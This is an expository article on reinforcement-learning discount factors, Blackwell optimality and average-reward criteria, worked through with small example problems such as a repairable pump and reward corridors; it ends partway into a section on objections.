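# Discount rates and discount factors: why a low discount factor fails systems that run for many steps

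## Discount factors, interest rates and how far ahead a system looks

A discount factor, usually written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a future reward counts today. A reward one step away counts for γ times its full amount, and a reward t steps away counts for γ^t times. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, trace the scheme to a model that the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937. The scheme is now a standard part of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take.

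The effect of a discount factor depends on how long a step lasts. A factor of 0.95 a year corresponds to an ordinary interest rate of about 5%, and a payment due in ten years keeps 60% of its value. If a controller acts once a second and uses 0.95 at every step, a reward one minute away keeps less than 5% of its value, and a reward 1,000 steps (about 17 minutes) away keeps roughly 5 × 10⁻²³. The controller may run for years, at some 31.5 million steps a year, but rewards beyond the first few minutes can't affect its choices unless they are astronomically larger than the nearer ones.

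### States, actions and values

Researchers usually describe a system of this kind as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model made up of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A small example is a pump that is either working or broken. Each hour it works, it earns 10 units and has a 10% chance of breaking by the next hour. When it is broken, the operator can either leave it alone, which earns nothing, or repair it, which costs 5 units and has it working again an hour later.

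A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The only decision here concerns the broken pump, so there are two policies to compare: always repair, and never repair. To score a policy, take the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on that it earns and form the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The average of this sum over everything that chance might do, for a given starting state, is the value of that state under the policy. The value function lists the values of all the states. Nobody has to add up infinitely many terms to find it, because the sum has a convenient structure, which *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, in its section *Decision Processes*, sets out: the value now equals the reward now plus γ times the value from the next step on. For the pump, with γ = 0.9 and a policy of always repairing, that gives two equations:

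V(working) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.9 × V(working) + 0.1 × V(broken)]

V(broken) = −5 + 0.9 × V(working)

The solution is 87.6 for a working pump and 73.9 for a broken one. If the operator never repairs, the values are 52.6 and 0. Always repairing does at least as well as any other policy from every state, so it is optimal.

Solving for γ with the same algebra shows that repair is optimal only when γ is above 10/29, or about 0.345. Below that, the optimal policy leaves the pump broken forever to save 5 units, even though a repaired pump earns twice that in its first hour of work.

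Running the pump is a continuing task because it has no natural end, unlike an episodic task such as a game of chess. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's inventory and controlling a data centre's temperature as other examples. One can score a policy in a continuing task without a discount factor by using its average reward, the long-run reward per step. With repairs, the pump works for ten hours out of every eleven on average, so its average reward is (10 × 10 − 5)/11, or about 8.6 an hour. Without repairs, it is zero. However, the average ignores anything temporary. In the textbook's example, if every step after the first pays $1, the average is the same whether the first step pays $1,000,000 or nothing.

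The idea of a Blackwell-optimal policy, one that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, links discounting and averaging. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, credit David Blackwell with proving in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. For the pump, that policy is "always repair", and it is optimal for every discount factor above 0.345, a lower threshold than in most real problems.

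### From a discount factor to an interest rate

To turn a discount factor into an interest rate, imagine a choice between one unit now and 1 + i units at the next step. The later payment is worth γ(1 + i) today. The two options are equally good when γ(1 + i) = 1, which gives

i = 1/γ − 1

A discount factor γ implies an interest rate of 1/γ − 1 per step, which is 5.26% at γ = 0.95. For a controller that acts once a second, that rate compounds every second, so an optimal policy under that factor takes 1 unit of reward now over 21 units a minute from now. In finance, the interest rate usually reflects a return that investors can earn, but a learning system's γ often doesn't correspond to any such return.

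A second conversion removes the dependence on the length of a step. Suppose that value decays smoothly at a rate ρ per unit of clock time, so that a reward keeps e^(−ρΔt) of its value after a delay of Δt. If Δt is the length of one step, that fraction has to equal γ, and so

ρ = −ln(γ)/Δt

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the discount rate in the sense used from here on. A factor of 0.95 with yearly steps means a discount rate of 5.13% a year, and with one-second steps it means 5.13% a second. Because ρ refers to clock time, it allows a comparison between systems that run at different speeds.

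In finance, 1 − γ is called the "effective discount rate". A bond that costs $95 today and pays $100 in a year earns its buyer $5. That is 5.26% of the $95 paid at the start, which is the interest rate, and 5% of the $100 received at the end, which is the effective discount rate. When γ is close to 1, the interest rate, ρ and 1 − γ are nearly equal, so confusing them does little harm. But at γ = 0.5, the interest rate is 100% per step, ρ is 69% and 1 − γ is 50%.

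In the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call γ itself the "discount rate", as do Naik and colleagues, including Sutton. When they write of increasing the discount rate towards 1, they mean giving the future more weight, whereas an economist who raises a discount rate gives the future less. "A high discount rate" can therefore describe either a far-sighted or a short-sighted system, so readers need to check which symbol the phrase refers to.

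### Horizon and half-life

If a system earns 1 unit at every step forever, the discounted sum is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 that is 100, the same as 100 steps of undiscounted reward. This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly the number of steps that matter in a decision. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) note in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that programs which plan by searching a tree of possible futures usually stop searching after 1/(1 − γ) steps.

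Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and 37% of the total weight lies further away than that. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more precisely, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen small fraction ε of the total weight. This number is the logarithm of ε to the base γ, rounded up. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, it is 459 steps.

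Setting ε to one half gives the half-life, ln(2)/−ln(γ), which is 69 steps for γ = 0.99. A reward that far away counts half as much as the same reward now, and half of the total weight falls on earlier steps.

| Discount factor γ | Interest rate per step | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 10 | 6.6 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
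| 0.99 | 1.01% | 100 | 69 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 6,931 | 0.90 |

Each extra nine in the discount factor multiplies the horizon by ten. In the last column, a reward 1,000 steps away weighs about 8,500 times as much under a factor of 0.999 as under 0.99, even though the two factors differ by less than 1%. It is usually better to think about the gap 1 − γ than about γ itself, because the gap shrinks tenfold from row to row.

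### The chance of ending

The discount factor γ can also be understood without interest rates, as the probability that a process continues from one step to the next. Suppose that rewards are not discounted, but that at every step the process has a probability 1 − γ of ending, whatever state it is in. The probability that it is still running at step k is then γ^k. The reward at step k arrives only if the process is still running, so on average it contributes γ^k times its full amount. These contributions add up to exactly the discounted sum. Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024) work through this interpretation for costs in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, and the same reasoning applies to rewards.

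On this reading, the effective horizon is the average lifetime. A factor of 0.99 describes a system with a 1% chance of ending at each step, which gives it an expected life of 100 steps. Half of such systems have ended by step 69.

Reinhardt and colleagues apply this to industrial equipment, modelled with one step per hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years contain 175,200 hours, so γ^175,200 must equal 0.7, which gives γ ≈ 0.999998. Treating the discount as a return on investment also leads them to conclude that long-lived engineering systems need factors extremely close to 1. With hourly steps, a factor of 0.99 describes equipment with an expected life of about four days and a chance of about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁶⁵ of lasting 20 years.

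This is a useful test of any proposed factor, but it makes two strong assumptions, that the risk is constant and that the designer knows it. Fedus and colleagues, drawing on work by Peter Sozou, keep the risk constant but treat it as unknown. They express it as a hazard rate λ, which equals −ln(γ) per step, and assign a probability distribution to λ. If that distribution is exponential with mean k, the weight of a reward t steps away is 1/(1 + kt) instead of γ^t. This is called hyperbolic discounting.

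The difference is large at long range. A hazard rate of 0.01 per step is close to what γ = 0.99 implies. If that rate is certain, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00005. If 0.01 is only the average of an exponential spread, the weight is 1/11, or about 0.09, which is some 2,000 times as much. A system that is still running after 1,000 steps probably had a low hazard all along, and the possibility of a low hazard gives distant rewards more weight. So a designer who picks 0.99 because "something might go wrong" is claiming to know the risk rather precisely. Naik and colleagues mention that hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so they suit only tasks that end.

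The risk of ending may also depend on what the system does. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a fixed γ can misrepresent such cases because it implies the same chance of ending for careful and reckless behaviour. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by multiplying γ by a second factor that depends on the current state and action, so the chance of continuing changes when the system violates a constraint.

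### Two jobs for one number

One reason to discount is that the rewards of a continuing task can otherwise add up to infinity, and infinite totals can't be used to tell better outcomes from worse ones. *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* points out that an endless stream of $1 rewards has the same infinite total as an endless stream of $100 rewards. If γ is below 1 and rewards stay within fixed limits, every discounted sum is finite.

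Another reason to discount is that it helps the algorithms converge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard account, in which discounting makes the basic update of dynamic programming a "contraction". The update starts from any guess at the value of every state, recomputes each value from the guesses for the states that can follow, taking the best action each time, and repeats. With discounting, each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds are guaranteed to reduce the error to 1% of its initial size. At γ = 0.9999 the same guarantee takes about 46,000 rounds, and at γ = 1 it disappears. Dewanto and Gallagher add that a lower discount factor makes some learning estimates less noisy but introduces a systematic error.

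Both of these reasons are conveniences, unrelated to what the designer wants. Two other reasons concern the goal or the world. The first is that people may prefer a reward sooner, or money may lose value through inflation. The second is that the process may stop, because somebody shuts the robot down or an engine fails.

Dewanto and Gallagher call discounting "inherent" when it is part of the task description and "artificial" when it is only part of the solution method. Jiang and colleagues use a separate discount factor for each role. The evaluation factor expresses what the designer wants, and it may be 1 if the designer does not care when rewards arrive, provided that the total reward stays finite. The training factor, which Jiang and colleagues call the "guidance" factor, is the one the learning algorithm uses, and it may be lower. They judge the policy found with the training factor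 by its score under the evaluation factor.

Suppose that the evaluation factor for the pump is 0.999. An algorithm that trains with 0.9 finds the policy "always repair", which is also the best policy at 0.999, so the lower factor saves a good deal of computing without making the policy worse. An algorithm that trains with 0.3 finds "never repair". Measured at 0.999, a broken pump is worth about 8,624 units under "always repair" and nothing under "never repair". The training factor is only a setting of the algorithm, but setting it below 0.345 loses all of that value.

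In practice γ often serves both purposes, and it can be hard to tell whether a published value was chosen to express a goal or because the algorithm behaved well with it. Naik and colleagues argue that for common algorithms, which pick the action with the highest discounted value, γ changes the problem that the algorithm solves, even when its users regard γ as a tuning parameter. A few lines of algebra give the safe range of γ for the pump, but in general the range depends on how long actions take to have their consequences, which is rarely known beforehand. Setting γ as close to 1 as possible also causes problems, since most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1.

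## A small reward now or a larger one later

Naik and colleagues illustrate the effect of a low discount factor with a task that has a single decision. In state 0, the action "left" gives a reward of +1 immediately, and the action "right" gives a reward of +2 after five time steps. The other states offer no choice, and the system always returns to state 0, where it chooses again.

Suppose that both routes take five steps and that the +2 arrives on the fifth. It then comes four steps later than the +1 would have come, so its weight is γ⁴. A system that always goes the same way collects the same payment every five steps, and its value in state 0 is

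V(left) = 1 + γ⁵ × V(left) = 1/(1 − γ⁵)

V(right) = 2γ⁴ + γ⁵ × V(right) = 2γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵)

The denominators are equal, so "right" is better exactly when 2γ⁴ > 1, or when γ is above 2^(−1/4), about 0.841. (If the +2 came five steps after the +1, the threshold would be 2^(−1/5), or about 0.871.) At γ = 0.8, going left has a value of 1.49 and going right 1.22. At γ = 0.9, the values are 2.44 and 3.20, so "right" is optimal.

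Comparing interest rates leads to the same answer. Waiting four steps to turn 1 into 2 returns 18.9% per step. A discount factor of 0.8 implies an interest rate of 25% per step, so the wait isn't worthwhile under that factor.

The routes need not be equally long. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications*, adapts an older example in which the system chooses between a printer loop and a mail loop. The printer loop takes five steps and pays 5 at the end, an average of 1 per step. The mail loop takes ten steps and averages 2 per step, so it must pay 20. (The text says 10, apparently by mistake. With 10 the averages would be equal, and the printer loop would win at every γ below 1.) The two values are

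V(printer) = 5γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵)

V(mail) = 20γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰)

The mail loop is better when 4γ⁵ > 1 + γ⁵. This means γ⁵ must be above 1/3, so γ must be above 3^(−1/5), or about 0.803. Comparing only the first payment on each loop would give a threshold of 0.758, which is too low because the printer loop pays a second time by the end of one mail loop. Schneckenreither corrects Sridhar Mahadevan's earlier figure of 0.75.

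### How much larger and how much later

The two-choice problem is a special case of a simple rule. Compare a reward of 1 now with a reward of R that comes n steps later. The later reward is worth Rγⁿ today, so it wins only if

γ > R^(−1/n)

The rule holds for a one-time choice and for a choice that recurs in loops of equal length, because the repetition multiplies both sides by the same amount. The table gives the threshold for some values of R and n.

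| Size of the later reward | 10 steps later | 100 steps later | 1,000 steps later | 1,000,000 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.933 | 0.9931 | 0.9993 | 0.9999993 |
| 10 times | 0.794 | 0.977 | 0.9977 | 0.9999977 |
| 1,000 times | 0.501 | 0.933 | 0.9931 | 0.9999931 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.251 | 0.871 | 0.986 | 0.999986 |

The delay affects the threshold far more than the size of the later reward does. When the threshold is close to 1, the system prefers the later reward only if 1 − γ is less than about ln(R)/n. This limit is inversely proportional to the delay but grows only with the logarithm of the reward. If the delay doubles, the reward has to be squared to keep the threshold the same.

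At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.000027. A system with this discount factor therefore chooses an immediate reward over one 37,000 times larger that comes 100 steps later. For a controller that acts once a second, 100 steps take less than two minutes.

Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, studies a version with streams of reward instead of single rewards, which he calls a "distracting" long-horizon problem. The system starts in a state where it can stay and earn a tiny reward ε at every step. A corridor of H steps with no reward leads to another state where it can earn 1 at every step. Staying is worth ε/(1 − γ) and walking the corridor is worth γ^H/(1 − γ), so the optimal policy is to stay whenever ε is greater than γ^H. This is the same rule as before, with R = 1/ε and n = H.

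With γ = 0.99 and a corridor of 1,000 steps, the optimal policy is to stay put for a reward of 0.0001 per step, even though the far end gives 10,000 times as much per step, forever. The system never leaves, because after each step it is in the same state and faces the same comparison.

### Losses that grow with the length of the run

If a choice comes up only once, taking a reward of 1 instead of 2 loses one unit, however long the system runs. In the two-choice problem, the choice comes up every five steps. The next table shows each policy's total reward over runs of different lengths, first undiscounted and then discounted at γ = 0.8, the factor at which going left is optimal.

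| Length of run (steps) | Total, always left | Total, always right | Discounted, always left | Discounted, always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 10 | 20 | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 1.49 | 1.22 |

Going left gives up one unit of reward per loop, so the loss grows in proportion to how long the system runs. After a million steps it is 200,000 units, half of the available reward. The discounted score doesn't reflect this loss. It hardly changes after the first 50 steps and is higher for going left throughout. An engineer who checked only the discounted score would conclude that the system was working perfectly.

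In the corridor problem, walking to the far end always takes 1,000 steps without reward, but the benefit grows the longer the system runs. With ε = 0.0001, a system that runs for a million steps earns 100 by staying and 999,000 by walking. But a system with only 900 steps left should stay where it is, because it would never reach the far end.

So a low factor can be the right choice. If the process in the two-choice problem has a 20% chance of ending at each step, the +2 arrives in only 41% of attempts, and going left is the right policy. In the terms of the previous section, 0.8 is then the evaluation factor. The system loses reward when the designer wants reward over a long life and 0.8 is only the training factor.

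### Blackwell's theorem

In each of these examples, the patient policy is optimal for every discount factor between some threshold and 1. Blackwell's theorem, mentioned in the previous section, guarantees such a threshold in every MDP with finitely many states and actions.

The proof is short, and Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out its steps. The values of the states under a fixed policy solve a system of linear equations, one for each state, in which γ appears as a coefficient. By Cramer's rule, a standard formula for solving such systems, each value is one polynomial in γ divided by another. For the broken pump of the previous section, under the policy of always repairing, the formula is

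V(broken) = (14.5γ − 5)/[(1 − γ)(1 + 0.1γ)]

The policy of never repairing has a value of zero. The denominator is positive for every γ below 1, so the ranking of the two policies changes only where 14.5γ − 5 = 0. This happens at γ = 10/29, or about 0.345, as found earlier.

For any two policies and any state, the difference between the policies' values is again a ratio of polynomials, which is zero only where its numerator is zero. A polynomial either is zero everywhere or has finitely many roots, so the two policies either tie at every γ or swap rank only finitely many times.

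We only need to compare policies that always take the same action in the same state, because at every γ at least one of these is optimal. There are finitely many such policies. For example, ten states with two actions each give 1,024. The number of swaps across all pairs of policies and all states is therefore also finite, so as γ rises toward 1 there is a last swap, at some value below 1. Above that value no two policies change places, so a policy that is optimal there stays optimal however close γ comes to 1. With infinitely many states or actions, there might be no last swap, and the argument would fail.

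By the same reasoning, the range of discount factors splits into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy. Dewanto and Gallagher credit this observation to Smallwood (1966), and *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates it as a consequence of the standard proof.

A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest possible average reward. But a policy with the highest average reward may not be Blackwell-optimal, as another of Schneckenreither's examples shows. One loop gives rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and another gives 0, 2, 0, 2. Both average 1 per step, but their discounted values are 2/(1 − γ²) and 2γ/(1 − γ²). The first is larger at every γ below 1, so only the first loop is Blackwell-optimal. The difference is 2/(1 + γ), which approaches 1 as γ approaches 1.

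### The Blackwell discount factor

It would be convenient if raising γ always brought the optimal policy closer to the Blackwell-optimal one, but it doesn't. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three actions:

- Action A pays 1 at once.
- Action B pays nothing at once, then 6, then −8.
- Action C pays nothing at once, then 8/3, then −16/9.

Nothing more happens after these payments. At discount factor γ, A has a value of 1 regardless of γ, B has a value of 6γ − 8γ², and C has a value of (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

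Below γ = 1/4, action A is optimal. Between 1/4 and 1/2, action B is optimal because its gain of 6 counts for more than the loss of 8 that comes a step later. Above 1/2, the loss counts enough to make A optimal again. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.3 therefore changes the optimal action from A, whose rewards add up to 1, to B, whose rewards add up to −2. Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove that such reversals can happen any number of times, at any chosen discount factors, in an MDP with just two actions. Someone who tunes γ by raising it a little and checking the results may therefore see them get worse first, or improve and then get worse again.

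Action C matters because its value is exactly 1 at γ = 3/4, so it ties with A. At every other discount factor, its value is below 1.

The classical definition of Blackwell optimality gives a policy a threshold, the lowest discount factor from which it is optimal all the way up to 1. For A, this is 1/2. However, an algorithm that solves the problem at γ = 3/4, above this threshold, may return C, which is also optimal there but isn't Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. In this example it is 3/4. They note that earlier authors, including Dewanto and Gallagher, had often treated the two thresholds as the same.

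In practice the difference is slight. A policy that isn't Blackwell-optimal can tie with a Blackwell-optimal one at only finitely many discount factors, and here a designer would have to choose exactly 3/4 for that to happen. The definition is useful mainly for guarantees. If someone can show that a problem's Blackwell discount factor is below some number, then any method for solving discounted problems will find a Blackwell-optimal policy when run at that number, whichever optimal policy it returns. In the two-choice problem, both definitions give 0.841.

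### Guarantees and how close to 1 they lie

Grand-Clément and Petrik proved the first such guarantee that makes no assumption about how the states connect. It does require every probability and every reward to be a whole multiple of 1/m for some whole number m. Let S be the number of states and r the largest reward, ignoring its sign, counted in units of 1/m. The Blackwell discount factor is then below 1 − η, where

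η = 1/[2 × N^(N/2 + 2) × (L + 1)^N]

with N = 2S − 1 and L = 2S × r × m^(2S) × 4^S.

The pump has two states. Its probabilities are multiples of 1/10, and its largest reward is 10, or 100 tenths. So S = 2, m = 10 and r = 100, which gives N = 3, L = 64 million and η ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁶. The formula guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy at a discount factor of 0.99999… (25 nines), while the true threshold is 0.345. At the guaranteed factor, the effective horizon is about 2.5 × 10²⁵ hours, or about 3 × 10²¹ years.

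The critical factor and γ = 1 are different roots of the same polynomial, which has whole-number coefficients. Two different roots can't be arbitrarily close together if the polynomial's degree and coefficients are limited. The formula gives a minimum distance that holds for every polynomial within those limits. The bound is this loose because the pump's polynomial is nowhere near the worst case.

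Later work has tightened the bounds a great deal. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, treat games between two players who control different states, of which an MDP is the one-player case. If nothing happens by chance, there are n states and the rewards are whole numbers no larger than W, ignoring their signs, they show that the gap between the critical factor and 1 is at least

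1/[24W × C(2n, n)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. They have a longer formula for problems that involve chance.

The sharpest bound comes from Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, who work with the interest rate per step instead of the discount factor. If M is the common denominator of the probabilities, every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal once the interest rate is below

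1/[4W × M^(n−1) × C(n + 1, k)]

where k is (n + 1)/2, rounded down. For the pump, with n = 2, M = 10 and W = 10, this is 1/1,200. The corresponding discount factor is 1,200/1,201, or about 0.9992.

The table compares the bounds on two small problems. It gives the gap 1 − γ, so larger numbers are better. The two-choice problem has nine states if each loop takes five steps.

| | Pump | Two-choice problem |
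|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Bound of 2023 | 4 × 10⁻²⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³² |
| Bound of 2025 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Bound of 2026 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Much of the latest improvement comes from comparing fewer policies. Allamigeon and colleagues show that it is enough to compare pairs that differ in a single state, which gives polynomials of lower degree with smaller coefficients. They then apply a classical result of Cauchy's: any positive root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients is at least 1/(2H), where H is the largest coefficient, ignoring signs. For the broken pump, comparing repair with no repair reduces to 19 − 10i = 0, where i is the interest rate per step. By Cauchy's result, the root must be at least 1/38. The actual root is 1.9, or 190% an hour.

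Even the new bound helps little in practice for larger problems. With 60 states, no chance events and rewards no larger than 1, it guarantees a gap of about 10⁻¹⁸. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic can't distinguish a number that close to 1 from 1 itself. Gaubert and colleagues had already described their own results as "still very close to 1", while the running time of the usual algorithms grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

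Better mathematics can't fully remove this difficulty, because in some small problems the true threshold is that close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one such problem. In the starting state, the system can do nothing and get no reward, or it can make an attempt, which gives a reward of −1. An attempt succeeds only if the system advances through a chain of states, with a 1/M chance of advancing at each link. If it fails, it either returns to the start or makes another attempt, again with a reward of −1. The last state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With ten states and M = 10, an attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, and making attempts is optimal only if the interest rate is below about one billionth per step.

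A designer probably would not want the Blackwell-optimal policy in such a case. Under that policy, the controller incurs a penalty for each of around a billion attempts before the first reward arrives. At one action a second, this would take more than 30 years, so a machine with a working life of ten years should almost certainly never start. Blackwell optimality is the right standard for a system whose lifetime is long compared with every delay in its task, but here the delay is longer than any likely lifetime.

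As far as anyone knows, problems without chance events are less extreme, though their thresholds can also approach 1 faster than any fixed power of the number of states. The most extreme cases that Allamigeon and colleagues could construct fall well short of their bound, so the worst case is still unknown.

### Choosing a factor without knowing the task

All of these bounds take the number of states, the size of the rewards and the denominator of the probabilities as given. Both papers on games note that without some assumption of this kind, no bound below 1 could hold for every problem. A learning system usually starts without this information.

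Collecting data doesn't necessarily help either. If an engineer estimates the pump's breakdown rate from a million hours of records, the common denominator of the probabilities may rise from 10 to a million. The 2026 bound on the gap then falls from 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.3 × 10⁻⁹, though the pump is the same and its threshold has barely changed.

Researchers commonly call a system "myopic" if its discount factor is 0. Denis asks whether a factor above 0, such as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, can be myopic too. He calls a factor myopic if it is below γ*, the lowest factor from which a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal for every factor up to 1. By this definition, 0.8 is myopic in the two-choice problem but not in the pump problem. In a corridor of a million steps, where the reward at the end is twice the immediate one, even 0.999999 is myopic.

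He also proposes a measure of the damage, "Blackwell regret", the value of a Blackwell-optimal policy minus the value of the policy that the system learned. Both values use γ* or the training factor, whichever is higher. In the two-choice problem, however, "left" and "right" tie at γ* = 0.841, so a system that trained with 0.8 and always goes left has a Blackwell regret of zero, although Denis says that a myopic factor always produces a positive regret. Calculating both values at a higher factor shows the loss. At 0.99, "left" is worth 20.4 and "right" 39.2, and at 0.999 the difference grows to about 199.

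Denis shows that for distracting problems, a designer needs to know three quantities: the distance to the better region, the reward there and the reward nearby. Together they determine the threshold through the rule above. If any one of them is unknown, then for every discount factor below 1 there is a problem, with the same values of the other two, in which that factor leads to a policy that does not have the highest average reward.

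Suppose a designer knows the far reward is 100 times the near one and chooses γ = 0.999. That factor is high enough for a corridor of at most 4,602 steps. If the designer knows instead that the corridor has 1,000 steps, the same factor fails whenever the far reward is less than 2.7 times the near one.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that for any finite collection of problems, any discount factor between the highest of their Blackwell discount factors and 1 is safe for all of them. But corridors of every possible length form an infinite collection. Their Blackwell discount factors get arbitrarily close to 1, so no single discount factor is safe for all of them.

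Even knowing the critical factor may not be enough, because just above it the best policy is only slightly better than the alternative, and an algorithm that estimates values with some error can pick the wrong one. Denis tested this on a small distracting problem whose γ* he had calculated, using delayed Q-learning, an algorithm that guarantees a nearly optimal policy with high probability. With a factor less than 10⁻¹⁰ above γ* and an error tolerance of 0.05, all five runs ended with the system staying at the small reward, after some 26 billion samples each. The two policies differed in value by only about 0.0005, so the worse policy still satisfied the guarantee. With a factor of 0.85, about 0.003 higher, and a tolerance of 0.1, all five runs found the Blackwell-optimal policy, after some 100 billion samples each. The difference in value was then about 0.0025, still far below the tolerance,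 so the guarantee alone doesn't explain the success. The experiment was small and changed both the tolerance and the factor, but the failure near the threshold is what the theory predicts.

A designer who knows little about the task therefore has reason to set γ well above any plausible threshold. A high γ makes learning harder, and Naik and colleagues conclude that maximising the average reward instead is better in continuing tasks.

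## Tasks that never end: discounted or average reward

The difficulty of choosing γ is one argument for average reward. Naik and colleagues also argue that discounting often fails to determine which policy is best in a continuing task. This problem arises when a system can't represent every policy, which is normal for large systems.

Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as every other policy's in every state. Comparing two policies therefore means comparing their values in each state. If one policy has higher values in some states and lower values in others, neither is better. This makes the ranking a partial order, which means it can leave some pairs of policies unranked.

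This does no harm in a small problem. Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that some policy is at least as good as all the others in every state, and a system that stores a separate action for each state can represent that policy. When there are too many states for a table, the system uses function approximation. A neural network, or another formula with a limited number of adjustable parameters, computes the action from features of the state, so states with similar features get similar actions. Such a system usually can't represent the policy that is best in every state, and often none of the policies it can represent is at least as good as the rest in every state.

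### Two states that look the same

Suppose a system alternates between states X and Y whatever it does. Action 1 gives a reward of 2 in X and 0 in Y. Action 2 gives a reward of 0 in X and 2.1 in Y. The system can't tell the states apart, so it has to choose actions the same way in both.

Under action 1, a system that starts in X receives a reward of 2 at every second step, which is worth 2/(1 − γ²). If it starts in Y, the same rewards come one step later and are worth γ times as much. The values for γ = 0.9 are as follows.

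| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 10.53 | 9.47 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 9.95 | 11.05 | 1.05 |
| Action 1 in X, action 2 in Y | 20.47 | 20.53 | 2.05 |

The policy in the last row is best from both states, but this system can't follow it. Of the other two, action 1 is better from X and action 2 is better from Y. Choosing between the actions at random doesn't help, because making action 1 more likely always raises the value from X and lowers the value from Y. The system has infinitely many policies, and no two with different values are comparable.

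The average reward ranks action 2 first. A higher discount factor would too. Action 2 is better from X when 2.1γ > 2, so it is better from both states when γ is above about 0.952. But that threshold depends on the rewards. If action 2 gave a reward of 2.001, the threshold would be 0.9995. If it gave exactly 2, the policies would have equal average rewards, but no discount factor below 1 would make them comparable.

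### An identity in which γ drops out

An obvious remedy is to combine the values of all the states into one score, with each state weighted by the share of time that the policy spends in it. Call this share d(s) and the score V̄. The value of a state is the reward there plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Now average both sides of that equation over the states, using the weights d(s):

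- The left side becomes V̄.
- The rewards average to r̄, the policy's average reward.
- If the present state follows the long-run distribution d, so does the next one, and the expected value of the next state therefore averages to V̄ again.

This gives V̄ = r̄ + γV̄, and so

V̄ = r̄/(1 − γ)

In the example, action 1 scores (10.53 + 9.47)/2 = 10, which is 1/0.1, and action 2 scores 10.5. Since 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, this score ranks policies by average reward at any discount factor, even γ = 0.

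A discounted algorithm can fail to maximise average reward. In the two-choice problem of the previous section, going left is optimal at γ = 0.8 but earns half as much as going right. This happens because common algorithms act greedily instead of maximising V̄. In each state they choose the action with the highest discounted value from that state, ignoring how the choice changes the time spent in other states. At γ = 0.8, switching from left to right lowers the value of the state where the choice is made from 1.49 to 1.22. However, the four states that follow on the right have values between 1.52 and 2.97, against 0.61 to 1.19 on the left, so the average over all five steps of the loop doubles from 1 to 2, consistent with the identity.

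Dewanto and Gallagher give an exact formula for how the average reward responds to a small change in the policy, which separates the two effects. The first term contains the discounted values of the actions that become more or less likely. The second, multiplied by 1 − γ, contains the change in the time spent in each state. Most algorithms leave out the second term because it is hard to estimate. Suppose a system that always goes left starts to go right with a small probability p. At γ = 0.8, the first term is −0.036p and the second is +0.236p, so the average reward rises by 0.2p. An algorithm that uses only the first term still moves back towards the left. At γ = 0.99, the first term alone is +0.184p, close to the true 0.2p.

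### Objections to the argument

A designer can turn discounted value into a proper objective by fixing the probabilities of the starting states and maximising the expected value at the start. Many algorithms that adjust a policy's parameters directly already do this. In the X and Y example, action 1 is then better if the probability of starting in X is above about 0.73, and action 2 is better otherwise.

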